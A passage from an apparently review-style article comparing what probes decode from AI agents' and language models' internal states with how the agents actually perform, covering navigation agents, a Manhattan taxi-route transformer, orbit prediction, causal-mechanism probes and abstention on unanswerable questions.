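The probe results are as expected from the theorem. On the first visit, no agent has any evidence about the controls. On later visits, agents with access to their history are in different states under the two conditions.

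The success rates are harder to interpret. An agent that always pressed the same button at the fork and kept going would succeed half the time, so a lack of memory doesn't by itself explain a score of 19%. Yamin and colleagues attribute the low score to the training, in which the same view called for opposite actions on different runs. The memoryless agent never settled on either action, and it often hovered at the fork or wandered back down the corridor until time ran out. The benefit of memory is therefore better measured against 50% than against 19%.

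The most successful agent that had to discover the condition receives its recent history again at every step, like a transformer with a short transcript. It doesn't carry anything from one step to the next.

The recurrent agents carry a state, and a probe could read the condition from it almost perfectly, yet the agents failed in more than a fifth of the tests. A recurrent agent that received the condition from the start did no better, while a memoryless agent given the same information succeeded every time, so missing information probably isn't the main reason for the failures. The recurrent networks may have been harder to train. The probe's later scores also cover only runs in which the agent returned to the fork, so a run in which the agent went the wrong way and kept going would count as a failure but not contribute to those scores.

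Repeated test runs also add little data, because the agent always starts in the same cell, its moves have fixed effects, and it takes no random actions during testing. A trained agent should therefore either always succeed or always fail with a given goal and set of controls. With eight trained agents and four combinations of goal and controls, each design has 32 distinct results. The design with three observations succeeded in 28, and the two recurrent designs succeeded in 24 and 25. These differences are too small to rank the designs.

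For the same reason, the 200 runs of each combination that supplied the probe's data are presumably identical, so the probe's test examples would repeat its training examples. The scores still show that the agents' states differ, which is all the theorem requires. But an untrained recurrent network might pass the same test, because its state would also differ after different movements.

Yamin and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict, from an agent's internal state, where each action at the fork would take it. For the recurrent agent that received only its position, the decoder was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. The agent with three observations used the controls more successfully, but their effects could be predicted less accurately from its state, with an error of 33% compared with 47% for guessing.

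### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) found a closer match between performance and memory in a much harder task. Their agents had to reach given coordinates in simulated copies of real houses, sensing only how far they had moved and turned. In houses they had never entered, they reached the goal 95.1% of the time, while agents without a memory almost never did. When the researchers limited how many past steps could affect an agent's memory, performance improved as they raised the limit to about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travelled 89 metres on average.

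Reaching the goal isn't strong evidence of a map, though. One hand-written rule heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. It reached the goal every time when an oracle told it whether to turn left or right. But its routes were less direct than the blind agents'. On a measure that gives 100% for always taking the shortest route, the rule scored 46%, the blind agents 62.9%, and an agent with a depth camera 83.0%.

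The blind agents' memory is the state of a recurrent network. A linear classifier detected from this state whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, although the agents had no collision sensor. The researchers also trained a larger network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the final state. The overlap between its plans and the real ones (the area they shared divided by the area they covered together) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for states from an untrained agent. Part of this overlap comes from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

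To find out whether a network could navigate with this information, Wijmans and colleagues copied an agent's final memory into a second blind agent, which then had to make the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0% for efficiency, 22 points more than the first. A fairer comparison is with second agents that received either an empty memory or one from an untrained network that had followed the same route, and the agent with the real memory scored 13 points more than either. The copied memory helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the goal back to the start.

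The second agent saved distance by leaving out the first agent's loops. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, 62% of journeys included at least one loop, and the loops took 101 steps on average. The second agent also crossed parts of the floor the first had never touched, for example cutting across a room instead of following its walls. These shortcuts were mostly small. On journeys where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path on the way out, and 0.55 metres on the way back.

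The transplant is better evidence than the floor plans because an agent acted on the information. But the second agent had trained with transplanted memories, and each memory came from the end of a journey, so the experiment doesn't show that the first agent used a map on its way to the goal. Researchers could test this by swapping in a memory from a different house halfway through a journey. An agent that relies on its map should then steer around walls that exist only in the other house.

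Results were mixed for sighted agents, which have a depth camera and navigate almost perfectly. Floor plans decoded from a trained agent's memory overlapped with the real ones slightly less than those decoded from an untrained agent's memory (40.1% against 42.9%), but they scored higher on a measure that averages accuracy on open floor and on obstacles (61.8% against 53.1%). A camera may remove the need for a detailed map, just as the mirror at the fork removed the need to remember the light. A sighted agent might also keep a simpler record, such as which rooms connect, that a decoder of floor plans would miss.

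### Taxi directions and the streets behind them

In the blind agents, good performance and a decodable map went together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) described models that seemed to have one without the other. They trained transformers on journeys through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection.

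Legal moves are weak evidence that a model stores information about the board. In a game where players drop discs into the seven columns of a grid with 1,000 rows, a move is legal unless the column is full. A model that picks columns at random stores no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations, using the logic of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should accept the same continuations after both. They call this compression. If two routes lead to different situations, the model should recognise continuations that are legal after only one of them, which they call distinction. They also added detours, in which they replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it considered least likely. The last column below gives the share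 of journeys that stayed legal when each turn had a 10% chance of such a detour:

| Routes in the training data | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal journeys, no detours | Legal journeys, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

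The model trained on random routes coped well until detours became very frequent. When each turn had a 75% chance of a detour, only 51% of its journeys stayed legal. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that this model's journeys implied. It included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct journeys as often as the model made them, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map, rather than a good map that it occasionally failed to follow.

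Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a mostly accurate map inside the same random-route model. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with an accuracy of at least 90%. They then changed the model's encoded position to one next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model made the correct turn from its new position on at least one journey. Requiring only one correct journey is a lenient standard, but the turn did depend on the encoded position.

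The researchers tested whether the model represented streets by injecting the activation pattern for one intersection, giving the model a turn, and checking which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct neighbour's pattern grew most for 76.6% of the streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also found a part of the internal state that represents the direction of the destination. When they ablated it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi went in that direction.

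According to Beckmann and colleagues, the illegal turns happen mostly because the model loses track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns, and 244 dimensions capture 90% of the variation between them. When the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. This happens mainly on long journeys with the destination still far away, which were very rare in training. The typical training journey started 9 moves from its destination, while the journeys used to reconstruct the map started a median of 32 moves away. Removing the noise in the position signal reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error.

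The researchers also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the probe found the same correct intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The test therefore seems to measure how hard the rest of the journey is more than whether the model recognises that two routes have met.

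This undermines Vafa and colleagues' inference that the model's internal map is incoherent, though not their observations that it makes illegal turns and struggles with heavy detours. Their control map may have looked so much better because the control's errors were scattered at random, whereas the model confuses particular intersections in particular circumstances. But Beckmann and colleagues' main analysis covers only the model trained on random routes. The two models trained on shortest routes did far worse on compression, distinction and detours, and may lack a usable map.

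The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues say that a model has recovered a map only if it can produce every legal sequence and no illegal ones. By that standard, a perfect internal map doesn't count as recovered if the model sometimes loses track of its position.

Other researchers have tried to improve the scores by changing the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training on the same data with a different objective gave a more consistent reconstructed map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression when models learn to predict several tokens at once. Beckmann and colleagues' results suggest checking whether such gains come from a better map, because a model could also score better by tracking its position more reliably.

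### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for stored knowledge by checking what a model learns easily from a little extra training. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further to predict this force in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true values, and its predictions were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula to describe its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the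 force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

The model may have learned to predict orbits without any equivalent of force. Johannes Kepler did the same in the 17th century, describing planets' paths as ellipses long before Newton explained them.

The failure to learn forces is also weaker evidence than it looks. A planet's orbit depends on the mass of its sun but hardly at all on its own mass, so two planets with very different masses can follow the same path. The force on the heavier planet is larger, but there is almost no way to infer this from positions alone, and only the comparison model was given the masses. The lack of mass information doesn't so easily explain the poor results for our own solar system, where each planet has a fixed mass and the model was given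 some of the true forces.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with Othello. After further training to predict the full board, a model often got some squares wrong, but its predicted board still allowed the right set of legal moves. They suggest that models group together boards that allow the same moves. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues also found grouping by legal moves, with 91% of intersections having patterns closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. But the individual intersections were still distinguishable, so a model that groups situations by their legal moves may still retain the differences between them.

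The Othello result is compatible with earlier experiments in which editing the internal board changed a model's moves, because a model can use its board to choose moves without using it to learn an unrelated task. Which tasks a model learns quickly is therefore better evidence of how easily it can use its knowledge for new purposes than of whether it has that knowledge.

### When a probe does better than the model

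An agent that learns only from rewards can fail to learn facts that a researcher might expect it to know. Suppose that in one world a button lights a lamp directly, while in another it closes a switch that lights the lamp. If the reward depends only on the lamp, every strategy earns the same in both worlds, so the agent's memory can't show which world it is in. If the two worlds are equally likely, a researcher who reads that memory can't do better than guessing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this argument in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*. In one of their simulations, a model predicted the next observation with 90.5% accuracy but scored only 0.24 out of 1 for identifying which variables each action directly changes.

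They also tested whether a language model's internal state contains such facts when they are available in its transcript. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read a record of controlled experiments in an artificial system and then a yes-or-no question about what an action directly changes, or after what delay. The researchers trained probes on 12 families of systems and tested them on six others. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on "yes" questions and "no" questions so that guessing scores 50%:

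| Method | Familiar mechanisms | Changed names | Changed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the question | 73.6% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Qwen's own preference for yes or no | 65.3% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Linear probe of the last layer | 95.8% | 84.7% | 58.3% |
| Nonlinear probe of the last layer | 94.4% | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| Simple rule that compares trials in the record | 100% | 100% | 100% |

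On familiar mechanisms, the linear probe scored about 30 points higher than Qwen's own answers. The model may have knowledge that it doesn't express, but the probe may also have relied on clues in the wording of the questions. A classifier that never saw the experiments also scored higher than Qwen, so the wording does contain clues to some of the answers.

The probes did much worse on the changed delays. Zhang and colleagues conclude that decoding a mechanism in familiar cases doesn't guarantee a stable answer when the mechanism changes. That describes the probes fairly, but it doesn't settle whether Qwen's internal state lacked the new delays. The comparison rule shows that the answers were in the record. The question-only classifier got every answer wrong, so it had probably learned to associate certain delays with "yes", and the change reversed the association. The nonlinear probe's score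 of 25% suggests a similar problem. A new probe trained on varied delays would be a better test.

Accuracy well below chance can be evidence of memory. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used TD-MPC2, a model that controls simulated robots. They trained a decoder to predict from the model's internal state which way a movement would change the robot's position or speed, and the decoder was right 91.9% of the time. They then reversed one of the robot's motors without updating the model, and accuracy for that motor fell to 5.7%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model had evidently retained the motor's old effect. With data from five states per motor, an update confined to the reversed motor raised its accuracy to 94.8% and left predictions for the other motors as good as before.

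### Questions that have no answer

An informal experiment from 2026 found a wide gap between a probe and a model's behaviour. It gave Llama 3.1 8B 3,369 questions, about 30% of which had no definite answer because they were, for example, subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A linear probe of the activations just before the response separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions:

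| Type of question | Answered | Abstained | Share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |

The model was slightly more likely to abstain when a question had an answer, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to what the probe detected. The unanswerable questions it answered were also, on average, further towards the "unanswerable" end of the probed direction than those it declined. If the model had been using that direction to decide when to abstain, the opposite should have happened.

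These results don't yet show that the model knew the questions were unanswerable and answered anyway. The answerable questions came from existing collections of trivia and similar material, while researchers had gathered the unanswerable ones separately. A probe could therefore tell the two groups apart by their style, and the experiment didn't include a text-only classifier to test for this. It is also reasonable for a model to abstain on a trivia question when it doesn't know the answer, and a thoughtful reply to a subjective question isn't necessarily a mistake. A small language model judged which replies counted as abstentions, and the experimenters checked 15 of its judgments by hand.

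If the probe still worked on pairs of questions with nearly identical wording, one answerable and the other not, its success would be much less likely to depend on style. The researchers could then push the activations towards "unanswerable" and see whether the model abstained more often. If it did, the model would be able to use the information but would normally give it too little weight. If it didn't, the probe might have found something that plays no part in the decision, or the push might have missed the place where the model uses the information.

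### The four combinations

Good performance and decodable information each depend on the test. The taxi model trained on random routes does well on ordinary journeys and badly when most of its turns are detours, and a floor plan that one decoder can't draw might be easy for another. With that qualification, each combination has several possible explanations and a different next step:

| Performance | Information | Example | Possible explanations | Next test |
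|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Decodable | The ForkWorld agent with three recent observations (Yamin and colleagues) | It uses the information; it carries the information but acts on something else; the information is in its current input | Replace the earlier observations with ones from the other condition and see whether it presses the other button |
| Good | Not clearly decodable | Sighted navigation agents (Wijmans and colleagues) | The current view is enough; the memory has a different format; the decoder is too weak | Switch off the camera partway through, and try to decode simpler records such as connections between rooms |
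| Poor | Decodable | Llama 3.1 8B on unanswerable questions | The probe detects the style of the question; the model doesn't use the information; another tendency outweighs it | Repeat the probe on questions with matched wording, then steer the activations and count abstentions |
| Poor | Not clearly decodable | Qwen2.5-7B on changed delays (Zhang and colleagues) | The model hasn't worked out the delay; the probe learned a pattern specific to familiar delays; the question doesn't bring out what the model can do | Train a probe on varied delays, and state the delay in the prompt to see whether the model's answers improve |
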